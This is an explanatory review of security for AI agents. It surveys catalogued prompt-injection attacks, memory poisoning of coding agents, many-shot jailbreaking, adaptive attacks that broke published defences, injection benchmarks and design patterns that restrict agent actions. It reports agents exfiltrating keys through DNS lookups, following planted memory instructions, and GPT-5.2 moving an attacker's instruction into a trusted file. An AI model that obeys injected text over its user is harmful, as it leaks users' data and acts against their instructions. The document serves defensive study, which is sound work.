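The record of attacks on AI agents is much shorter. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) matches eleven attacks on agents and related tools to the established security principles they broke. By the paper's descriptions, all eleven broke secure information flow, the rule that a system should control where data may travel and which sources may direct its actions. Ten also broke at least one other principle. In the table, "trusted base" means the parts of a system that must behave correctly for its security guarantee to hold.

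| Target or name of attack | What the attacker achieved | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private data in a link that the user then clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (ports) | Put the agent's whole file system on the public internet | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memories | Planted a memory that kept sending conversations to the attacker | Protection of the trusted base |
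| Amp | Had the agent rewrite its own settings and run unauthorised commands | Protection of the trusted base |
| DeepSeek | Ran a script in the victim's browser and stole the login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Took over a terminal through control codes in the model's output | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Had the agent copy personal data from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | None |
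| Devin (secrets) | Had the agent send stored secrets to the attacker's server | Least privilege |
| Cursor | Leaked credentials through a malicious ticket in a project tracker | Least privilege, complete mediation, protection of the trusted base |
| Claude Code | Smuggled out keys inside internet address lookups | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | Had the agent paste a malicious command into a terminal | Least privilege, allowance for human error |

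Christodorescu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate variety. Ten of the eleven come from the blog of one co-author, Johann Rehberger, and all eleven start with prompt injection. Because the cases all belong to one attack class, we cannot use them to estimate how often new classes appear, but they do show how many kinds of damage one class can lead to once an agent has tools.

Hindsight also makes eleven out of eleven look more impressive than it is, because a principle as broad as "control where data travels" covers any theft of data. A fairer test is whether the principle would have prompted a specific restriction beforehand, and not all of the cases pass it.

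An engineer who believed that a program must not edit its own security settings would have locked Amp's settings file without having heard of prompt injection. Claude Code is harder to judge. Anthropic had the right principle and already required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it misjudged `ping` and let it run without asking. Before `ping` checks whether another computer responds, it looks up that computer's address. If the agent puts a stolen key into the name it looks up, whoever runs that domain can read the key.

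ChatGPT Operator probably fails the test. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend sandboxing or information-flow control for it, but say that building such a mechanism for machine-learning models is still an open problem. A principle may alert designers to a risk, but it doesn't protect users if nobody knows how to implement it. They conclude that old principles can stop many attacks on agents, while some classes expose "genuinely new problems". One is determining which permissions an agent needs. A phone app's developer can list them, but an agent receives its task in a sentence from a user who may have no security training and may change the task a minute later.

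In a better study, researchers would write down the restrictions first, then wait to see whether they stop new attacks. Chrome's Site Isolation had a roughly similar test when Spectre appeared. Nobody has yet done this for a large sample of agents.

### How many classes are there?

A broader classification appeared in November 2026. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, drew on 98 sources published up to July and identified 284 attacks on agents, which they sorted into eight classes:

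- attacks through tools and their descriptions (70)
- prompt injection (57)
- malicious add-on skills and other supplied components (51)
- poisoned memory and document stores (34)
- attacks on agents that write code or operate a computer (24)
- hidden backdoors (19)
- attacks that spread between agents (18)
- manipulation of goals and plans (11)

The estimate that at most eight of the 284 attacks opened a new class depends on how finely the researchers divided their categories. They also had trouble agreeing on what counted as one attack. Two coders working independently recorded 367 distinct attacks between them, but only 164 were recorded by both. When both had assigned a class to the same attack, they chose the same one 79% of the time. Truong-Le and colleagues also warn that their numbers reflect what researchers have written about, which may differ from what happens to deployed agents.

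The eight categories also overlap, because many of them are forms of prompt injection. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, a tool's description, a stored memory or a message from another agent, and the underlying weakness is the same each time. The backdoors and the components that contain ordinary malicious code involve different weaknesses.

Public lists of AI attacks have also been growing. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems that began in 2020, gained 14 entries on agents in October 2025 with help from the security company Zenity. OWASP, a non-profit group known for its rankings of web security risks, published a top ten for agents that December. A longer list may reflect more attack classes, finer distinctions between them, or more people looking. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) extended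 a literature search by a year, and the number of papers on memory attacks that last across sessions doubled, but only from three to six.

Known attack classes may be a more urgent problem than new ones. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a specific safeguard to a specific attack. Researchers had tested the safeguard against the attack in only 278 of those cases, and the protection was strong in 32. Developers had a fix for SQL injection and neglected it, whereas no one has yet shown that a strong defence exists for many of the described attacks on agents.

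### Classes that arrive with new abilities

Chu argues that some attacks on agents have no direct analogue in traditional software. For example, a document that an agent reads during a routine search can corrupt its long-term memory, causing it to misbehave weeks later in an unrelated session. This attack only works on agents that have long-term memory. More generally, a new ability can create a class of attack that earlier designers had no reason to consider.

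Many-shot jailbreaking arrived this way. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and adds the real request at the end. The model picks up the pattern from the examples and continues it. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that a handful of examples usually failed while a few hundred often worked. Roughly, with *n* examples,

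reluctance ≈ *C* × *n*^(−α)

where reluctance is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, and *C* and α are constants fitted to the model. Each doubling of *n* therefore cuts the reluctance by the same proportion. Extra safety training raised *C* but left α about where it was, so the attacker needed a longer prompt and then succeeded anyway.

At the start of 2023 a typical model accepted around 4,000 tokens, too few for hundreds of exchanges unless each was very short. A year later some models accepted a million. Developers had lengthened the input for good reasons, such as letting people ask about whole books, but this also made the attack possible. Language models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt had been a selling point since 2020, so somebody could have asked what they would learn from hundreds of bad examples once there was room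 for them.

Poisoned memory is the other clear example. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which read text files about the user's projects and preferences when they work. The researchers planted malicious instructions in those files, then gave the agents ordinary tasks, running ten trials for each combination of model and attack. Newer models have since replaced the four they tested.

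| Model | Prints the user's private key | Installs a package with known flaws | Recommends the attacker's credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The zeros don't prove resistance, because an attack that works a quarter of the time would still fail in all ten trials about 6% of the time. GPT-5.2's zero for the package is also misleading, because the model treated the instruction as legitimate but failed to carry it out. In one sequence of sessions, it moved the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace.

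Attacks through memory are different because a refusal doesn't end them. When Gadgil and colleagues ran several sessions in a row, Opus 4.7 refused to expose the key every time, but it tended to leave the user's files alone, and the malicious instruction was still in the file at the end of every sequence. A weaker model that opened the same project later could still follow it. With Haiku 4.5, the attack's success rate rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the later one, apparently because the model found the malicious lines in its own earlier code and treated them as normal practice.

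Gadgil and colleagues planted the instructions themselves, which leaves an important gap in the experiment. In early tests, they tried to use outside content to make an agent write such instructions into its own memory, but this did not readily work. An attacker would need another way to plant them, such as a configuration file that users copy from a public website.

Gadgil and colleagues compare the attack to stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a script on a website, for example in a comment, and it runs in the browser of everyone who later opens the page. So the attack had a precedent, contrary to Chu. Designers could have foreseen from it that someone would poison an agent's memory, but they would still have had no ready-made fix. A website can mark a stored comment as text, so that the browser displays it without running it. But an agent's memory is useful because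 the agent follows what is written there.

### New attacks that AI has found

AI systems have begun to find new attacks, and the clearest cases come from cryptography. HAWK, a digital signature scheme for proving who sent a message, was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK had not been deployed, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

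In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of certain problems about regular grids of points in very many dimensions. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives an algorithm with which a quantum computer could solve certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n* but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. For example, at *n* = 1,024, *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

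The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not break the two main US standards of this type, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep moving to the new systems. NIST said in December that it remained confident in its standards.

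HAWK was one scheme, so we can infer little about others from its failure. The lattice algorithm is closer to a new class of attack because it applies to a family of problems. In both cases a model found something that specialists had looked for and missed, which is strong evidence that AI can make new attacks appear more often.

### What attackers are doing with AI

So far, attackers seem to be using AI mostly to exploit known kinds of weakness. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that the UK's NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. The attackers combined hacking frameworks, which security testers had built for their own use, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They gained speed, scale and persistence, but the agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited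 are new or novel".

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had made the same point three weeks earlier. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Horne blamed vulnerabilities that people had "tolerated for far too long" and that AI now lets attackers find and exploit on a much larger scale. This fits the NCSC's earlier forecast that, in the years to 2027, AI would increase attacks on known flaws in systems without the latest fixes.

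These findings are compatible with the HAWK attack, which took a leading model, a researcher and $100,000 to find. That is a large effort by the standards of ordinary crime, and an attacker who can get into a company through a flaw it should have patched last year has little reason to spend that much. The NCSC's evidence also covers only about three months, and it shares the bias that Stone worried about, since incident responders recognise familiar attacks more easily. Cheap models will probably be able to do later what expensive ones did in July. The NCSC later warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations.

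For now, AI puts more pressure on defences against known classes of attack than on those against unknown ones. That favours designs such as memory-safe languages over patching each flaw after someone finds it.

### Searching for new classes before release

Grossman holds that defenders learn which attacks matter only after deployment. HAWK is a counterexample, though a special one, because its reviewers were already searching for attacks before release. An AI model improved the search enough to find one, so the designers could withdraw the scheme without any user having to replace it.

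Such a search can cost much less than a late discovery. Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing a broken signature scheme after release would cost its users $50 million more than withdrawing it beforehand. A $100,000 search would then pay for itself if it had better than a 1-in-500 chance of finding the break. Before release, makers also have advantages that outside attackers lack, including the source code, the design documents and the power to delay.

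Finding no flaw proves much less than finding one. Experts reviewed HAWK for two years without finding a fatal flaw, and then an AI model found one in 60 hours. A maker who searches with this year's model learns little about what next year's will find, and attackers can keep searching as long as the product is in use.

Agents are also harder to search for attacks than ciphers. A cipher's designers state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do and how many steps an attack should take, so a model can tell when it has succeeded. Few makers of agents could state their security goals that precisely. A model could try thousands of times before release to violate "the agent must never send this file outside the company", but "the agent must not be misled" is too vague to test this way. Makers who want to use AI to look for unknown attacks therefore have to decide first what an attacker must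 never achieve, which they can do before anyone has found a way to achieve it.

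## Can the model itself be trained to resist attacks it has not seen?

Training can make a model much harder to fool with wordings it wasn't trained on, but so far it lowers the rate of successful attacks without guaranteeing that any particular attack will fail. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 followed an injected instruction on about one in a thousand first attempts in a widely used test. A year earlier, researchers had broken twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The results differ partly because models have improved, and partly because the researchers put much more effort into their attacks than the test involves.

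### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Before a model answers, the software around it combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any emails or web pages the agent has fetched into one text. The software puts a special marker before each part and then splits the text into tokens. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers separate the parts. The model processes a malicious line in an email through the same mechanism as the user's request, so developers have to teach it, by example, to follow the text after one marker and not the text after another.

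In December 2025, the NCSC's David C described LLMs as "inherently confusable" deputies, comparing them to an older problem that engineers call the confused deputy. Suppose a company's reporting program has permission to write to any folder, including payroll. A clerk with no access to payroll asks the program to save a report and names the payroll file as the destination, so the program overwrites the file. A programmer can fix this by making the program check the clerk's permissions instead of its own. The fix works because the request arrives with the clerk's account attached, and the clerk can't change the account by typing something different in the request.

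Parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection, but developers cannot apply the same fix inside a language model. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has an LLM score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model's output depends on all the text before it, including the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's line, and does not show whose instructions the model followed. David C therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

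This is a good argument that a model cannot guarantee the separation, but we can't infer from it how often a well-trained model will fail. A model with no built-in boundary could fail on half of all attacks or on one in a million. Only experiments can measure the failure rate, and their results depend heavily on who is attacking.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. But their designers had usually tested them on a fixed list of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which an attacker builds with knowledge of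 the defence and adjusts to it. They drew on four families:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a second language model to write attacks, and reward it when one works.
- Search attacks keep a pool of attack texts and have a language model produce variations on the best ones.
- In human red-teaming, people write the attacks themselves. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

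| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Adds instructions, marks the trusted text or repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Training (3) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (4) | Has a separate model flag suspicious text | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Secret checks (2) | Runs a hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know about | All cases for one, 76% to 95% for the other |

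Testing against a fixed list of attacks can be very misleading. Meta-SecAlign, one of the trained models, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on one such list, but the search attack raised it to 96%. On a set of tasks that both the search attack and human participants attempted, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans together succeeded on every task.

Nasr and colleagues stress that they invented no fundamentally new attack. They carefully applied existing ideas, so their attacks were new variants of known ones, which should be the easiest kind of unknown attack to stop. Grossman worries about attacks that nobody has imagined, but these defences failed against much less novel ones.

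However, Nasr and colleagues deliberately designed the experiment to favour the attacker. They used large computing budgets and tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. When they tested filters, the attacking program also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which few real attackers would get. The researchers accept that filters still block unsophisticated attacks.

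### What image classifiers had already taught

Researchers met the same problem years earlier with image classifiers. An attacker alters a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and the defender adds altered pictures to the training data. Nasr and colleagues recount that this defense failed quickly against adaptive attackers when the defender had prepared the altered pictures in advance. Training gave meaningful protection only when the defender kept computing new worst-case alterations against the model as it learned, and then only against the kinds of alteration used in training.

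Daniel Kang and colleagues studied that last limit in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They trained classifiers against one or several kinds of image alteration, from tiny changes to every pixel to simulated fog and snow, and then attacked each classifier with kinds it had not been trained on. The training gave little protection against these new kinds.

This history is discouraging, because fog differs from pixel noise roughly as a new attack class differs from a new variant of a known attack. But there is some reason to expect better from language models, because the simple rule "ignore any instruction in this part of the input" covers every wording of a prompt injection, while no simple rule covers every way of altering a picture. It is still difficult to get a model to learn the rule itself rather than the surface features of the training examples.

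### SecOPD and feedback on every token

A method from August 2026 seems to have come closer to teaching that rule. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, noticed that a model under attack often answers both the user's question and the attacker's. Earlier training methods gave the whole answer a single score, which could not separate the good part from the bad. SecOPD scores each token:

1. The researchers take an ordinary task and make a second copy with an instruction injected into its data.
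2. The model in training answers the injected copy.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean version and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer.
4. Training makes each token more or less likely according to its score.

The score of a token is

score = log(*p*_clean) − log(*p*_attacked)

where *p*_clean is the probability that the frozen copy gives the token on the clean input, and *p*_attacked is the probability that the model in training gives it on the injected one. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for an explanation of biodiversity, and the injected text asks for an extra sentence about winter. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model under attack starts the winter sentence with probability 0.9, while the frozen copy would have done so with probability 0.0001. The score is about −9.1, so training pushes hard against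 that token. A word of the biodiversity answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 scores about +0.2, and training barely changes it.

Peng and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and attacked it with PISmith, which trains a new attacker model against each defence. In the table, an attack counts as successful if any of ten tries works. AgentDojo is a test in which agents use tools for simulated banking, travel and office tasks.

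| Training method | Fixed attacks | PISmith (adaptive) | AgentDojo (fixed attacks) | AgentDojo tasks done when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| GRPO, one score per answer | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

Most of the training examples placed an instruction at the beginning or end of the data, so PISmith's optimised attacks were new to the model. The fall from 94.0% to 9.0% is therefore evidence that training can carry over to unseen wordings, even when the attacker adapts. Peng and colleagues say the result challenges the view that "you cannot rely on the model to be secure".

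The AgentDojo result is weaker evidence because the attacks came from a fixed list, and Meta-SecAlign also looked safe on such a list until somebody adapted attacks to it. The test is still a fair check on a new setting, since the training included no tool use. So far, SecOPD has been tested against only one strong adaptive attack, on one model, and not in a competition among human attackers. Peng and colleagues also counted a PISmith attack as successful only if two AI judges agreed in all six of their checks that it had succeeded, so they may have missed some successes.

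Peng and colleagues expect that stronger prompt injection attacks may break their model. SecOPD doesn't defend against jailbreaks, and it requires software that reliably labels which parts of the input to trust.

### What developers report about current models

AI companies publish some injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, built from attacks that people submitted to public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions, and their co-authors include people from several AI companies and from the British and American government institutes for testing AI. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The figures below are the chances that an attacker has succeeded at least once after a given number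 of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

These figures are from September, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose card *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed in November. The September figures are far lower than those for the older Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts and 33.6% of series of ten, also in a Gray Swan benchmark. The two benchmarks contain different attacks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is probably large.

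A determined attacker would probably succeed more than 0.1% of the time. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on many models, and Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors had not targeted, because attackers tailor their attacks to the model they are targeting and targeted models usually do worse. The attacks are therefore new to Fable 5.1 but not adapted to it. Anthropic's general blocking filters, which can pass a request to an older model, were also on during the tests, so the figures do not isolate the effect of training.

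The result for Opus 5 shows how much the choice of attacks matters. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported its rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%. The rate rose to 4.8% in the September card, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added. The newer attacks probably explain much of the rise, although requests that the filters passed to the older model may also have contributed.

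OpenAI's results show a similar gap between kinds of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker entered in the chat. The three GPT-5.6 models had average failure rates between 2.94% and 3.77% when the attacks came through tools and outside content. We cannot use these numbers to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's because the companies ran different tests. VentureBeat compared AI companies' safety documents earlier in the year and found that only Anthropic's showed how the failure rate grows with repeated attempts, while Google's had no injection results.

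### From one attempt to a hundred

Repeated attempts matter because a failed injection usually costs the attacker very little. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1%, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The chance rises to 63% with *p* = 1% and to about 99% with Opus 4.5's 4.7%.

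Gray Swan measured a success rate of only 63% against Opus 4.5 after a hundred attempts. Attempts on the same task aren't independent, because they have a lot in common. Suppose that half the tasks are immune and that attacks on the other half work 9.4% of the time. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 4.7%, but a hundred attempts on each task will break nearly all of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, or about 50% of all tasks. The formula can also underestimate the success rate, because it assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first, whereas a person who studies each failure will improve.

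The calculation is simpler when the attacker has many targets. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If it works on 0.1% of the agents that read it, the attacker can expect one success on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### The same attack in a different place

Nobody can test a model against an attack class that nobody has described. The nearest substitute may be to move a known attack to a part of the input where developers did not expect it. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, did this with 13 models in AgentDojo, putting the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool.

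Moving the attack between tool outputs and descriptions changed which models looked safest. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (45%) swapped order. About half would swap if the two rankings were unrelated, so a model's rank in one test was a poor predictor of its rank in the other. The attack succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 8.8% of the time in tool outputs and 74.6% in descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%.

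But most models had no large hidden weakness. Testing only tool outputs would have underestimated a model's worse rate by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The average gap was 9.1 points, and a few models account for most of it. Sakib and colleagues also used one fixed text in each test, so they did not test attacks tailored to each place.

A single model's resistance also varies by setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt, rising to 78.6% by the 200th. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in a later test of browser agents with 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true success rate could still be about 2%.

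A new model can resist most attacks at least as well as its predecessor and still be more vulnerable to some. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the new model is worse at resisting malicious instructions that users paste in themselves, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the differences that developers should plan for. An employee who pastes a stranger's email into the chat puts the stranger's words in the part of the input that the model normally obeys. Better training on the labels that mark where text comes from won't help much here, because the email is labeled as the user's own words.

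### What a lower rate is worth

Training is still useful, because a company that faces a thousand injection attempts a year is much better off if one succeeds than if fifty do. Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. Without extra safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.0% against the later Opus 4.5. New safeguards around Opus 4.5 cut its rate to 1.4%, so the larger part of the total reduction came from outside the model's own training.

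A more resistant model also makes attackers work harder. Hofer and colleagues found that their best single-task method succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but attacks succeeded only about 5% of the time against GPT-5. Attacks they developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker would have to experiment on GPT-5 itself.

Those experiments can expose the attacker. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and that defenders who watch for failed tool calls may notice the early stages. This monitoring is far more useful when attacks on the model succeed less often. Suppose, with invented figures, that each failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting a company, which then shuts the attacker out. If the attempts are independent, an attack that works half the time will succeed before the alarm in 99% of cases,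 compared with only about 9% for an attack that works once in a thousand attempts.

But an attacker can avoid the company's monitor by testing attacks on a private account with the same model, then sending the victim only the version that works. Only the model's provider might notice the testing. A low average success rate offers little protection against someone who has already found an attack that works. How much the attacker can then steal or destroy depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

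## How can a design restrict an AI agent without knowing the attack?

A design can restrict an agent without knowing the attack if ordinary software, rather than the model, decides which actions run. The designer assumes that a model may output anything once it has read a stranger's text, and limits what any output can cause. This limit doesn't depend on why the model misbehaved, so it applies to both familiar phrasings and techniques nobody has described. In tests, such designs have stopped most or all of the attacks, even when researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output. They have also prevented agents from completing some of the tasks they otherwise could, from less than a tenth to more than half.

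### Why the attack does not matter

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe a design in which the model never operates a tool itself. The model proposes an action from a fixed list. A checker that contains no language model allows or denies the proposal, and a separate program carries out whatever the checker allowed. The checker looks at the action *a*, its parameters *p* and the context *c*, such as who the user is and what the session may touch. Roughly, their theorem is

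if check(*a*, *p*, *c*) = deny, then no sequence of model outputs can make *a* run.

The claim covers every sequence of outputs, including those that future attacks will produce. The proof is short because every tool call must pass through the checker.

The theorem holds only if the checker works correctly, every action passes through it, and the attacker cannot write the context that the checker relies on. The last condition is easy to overlook. The theorem also does not cover attacks that bypass the model, such as using Spectre against the processor running the checker.

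The people who built these designs already knew about prompt injection, as Grossman could object, but the check doesn't refer to it. *APPA* (2026), which describes another design of this type, assumes that a model may propose arbitrary tool calls because of injected text, hallucination or poor reasoning. The same check applies in each case, and would also apply to a model with a hidden backdoor.

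Bhattarai and Vu limit their claim to authorisation, meaning the agent takes no action the policy forbids. A user who is allowed to send email can still send something harmful, and a hijacked model can still give bad advice.

### Reference monitors, least privilege and default deny

A reference monitor is a check that every action must pass. The idea comes from Anderson's 1972 report. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists its three requirements: the monitor must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. The coding agent Amp failed the second requirement when an attacker got it to rewrite its own settings. A language model used as the monitor would be far too large to verify, and an attacker could inject instructions into it too.

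Under least privilege, the monitor should allow only the access that the task needs. Under default deny, it blocks everything not explicitly allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder called default deny "fail-safe defaults" in 1975.

Default deny is especially useful against unknown attacks because a designer only has to know the task to list the allowed actions. Listing forbidden actions would require predicting what attackers will try. An unforeseen attack will often need an action that isn't on the allowed list, and the monitor will refuse that action.

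*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) applies the principle to tools. Its software uses the verbs in each tool's name and description to sort an agent's tools into those that read and those that change something. It blocks any tool it can't sort, so when a tool's name contains an unusual verb, the agent loses the use of that tool but is no less safe.

### A calendar with hostile text in it

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send today's schedule to my boss John Doe." The assistant can read the user's calendar and search, send and delete email. Anyone can send the user a calendar invitation, and an attacker has sent one. Its description tells the assistant to find a security code in the mailbox, email it to the attacker and delete the original message.

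The request comes from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), and the hostile text resembles one that Narisetty and colleagues found in a test log. In that log, a small model read the text, ignored it and answered the user's question, but a designer can't count on that outcome.

With no restrictions, a hijacked assistant can do everything the attacker asks. Least privilege keeps the security code safe, because this task doesn't require searching or deleting mail and the software can switch those tools off. But the task requires reading the calendar and sending an email, and these two permissions are enough to send the user's schedule to the attacker.

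A rule about the tool's parameters can close that gap. Progent, one of the designs that Narisetty and colleagues discuss, checks both the name of each tool and the values the model tries to pass to it. A rule could allow email only to John's address, so that hostile text could change the message but not the recipient. However, each new request needs its own rule, which in Progent is normally written by a language model, and that model's mistakes matter a great deal.

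### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle.

- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results.
- **Plan-then-execute.** The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted data.
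- **Map-reduce.** A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. The software then combines the answers.
- **Dual LLM.** One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted data. Another reads the data but has no tools.
- **Code-then-execute.** The model writes a complete program before it reads untrusted data, and ordinary software runs the program.
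- **Context minimisation.** The software removes the user's request from the model's input before the model writes its answer, so that hostile text in the request can't shape the answer.

An action selector could handle the calendar request if its menu included "email my schedule to a contact". Ordinary code would copy the events into the email, so no model would read the hostile text. John would still receive that text with the schedule. Context minimisation would not help here, because the hostile text is in the calendar, not the request.

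**Plan-then-execute** deals with the request in five steps:

1. The model reads the request and the descriptions of its tools, but nothing from the calendar.
2. It writes a plan with two actions: read today's calendar, then send an email to john.doe@company.com. It leaves the body of the email blank.
3. The software locks the plan and reads the calendar, which brings in the hostile text.
4. The model writes the body from the events it has been given.
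5. The software sends the email to the address in the plan.

The hostile text can take over the model in step 4, but by then the model can no longer add an action or change the address. The attacker gets neither the security code nor the schedule, but controls the body of the email, so John may receive a false schedule or a message in the user's name asking him to approve a payment.

The pattern gives less protection if the plan fixes only the names of the tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file-tidying assistant whose plan is to run one command that finds files and another that moves them. Hostile text could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive without departing from the plan.

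**The dual LLM pattern** was proposed by the programmer Simon Willison in 2023. It uses a privileged model, a quarantined model and an orchestrator, which is an ordinary program:

1. The privileged model asks for today's calendar. The orchestrator reads it, stores the result under the name `$SCHEDULE` and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a tidy version of `$SCHEDULE`. The quarantined model reads the events, including the hostile text, and writes one. The orchestrator stores it as `$BODY`.
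3. The privileged model asks to send `$BODY` to John.
4. The orchestrator replaces `$BODY` with the actual text and sends the email.

John faces the same risk as before, because the attacker may control what the quarantined model writes. But the privileged model has read nothing hostile, so it can safely keep choosing new actions as the task develops, which a locked plan doesn't allow.

A small change to the request exposes a weakness. Suppose the user says, "Send my schedule to whoever is organising my three o'clock meeting." The address now has to come from the calendar. The quarantined model looks it up, but the hostile text supplies the attacker's address. The privileged model then chooses the right tool but sends the schedule to the attacker, without seeing the address.

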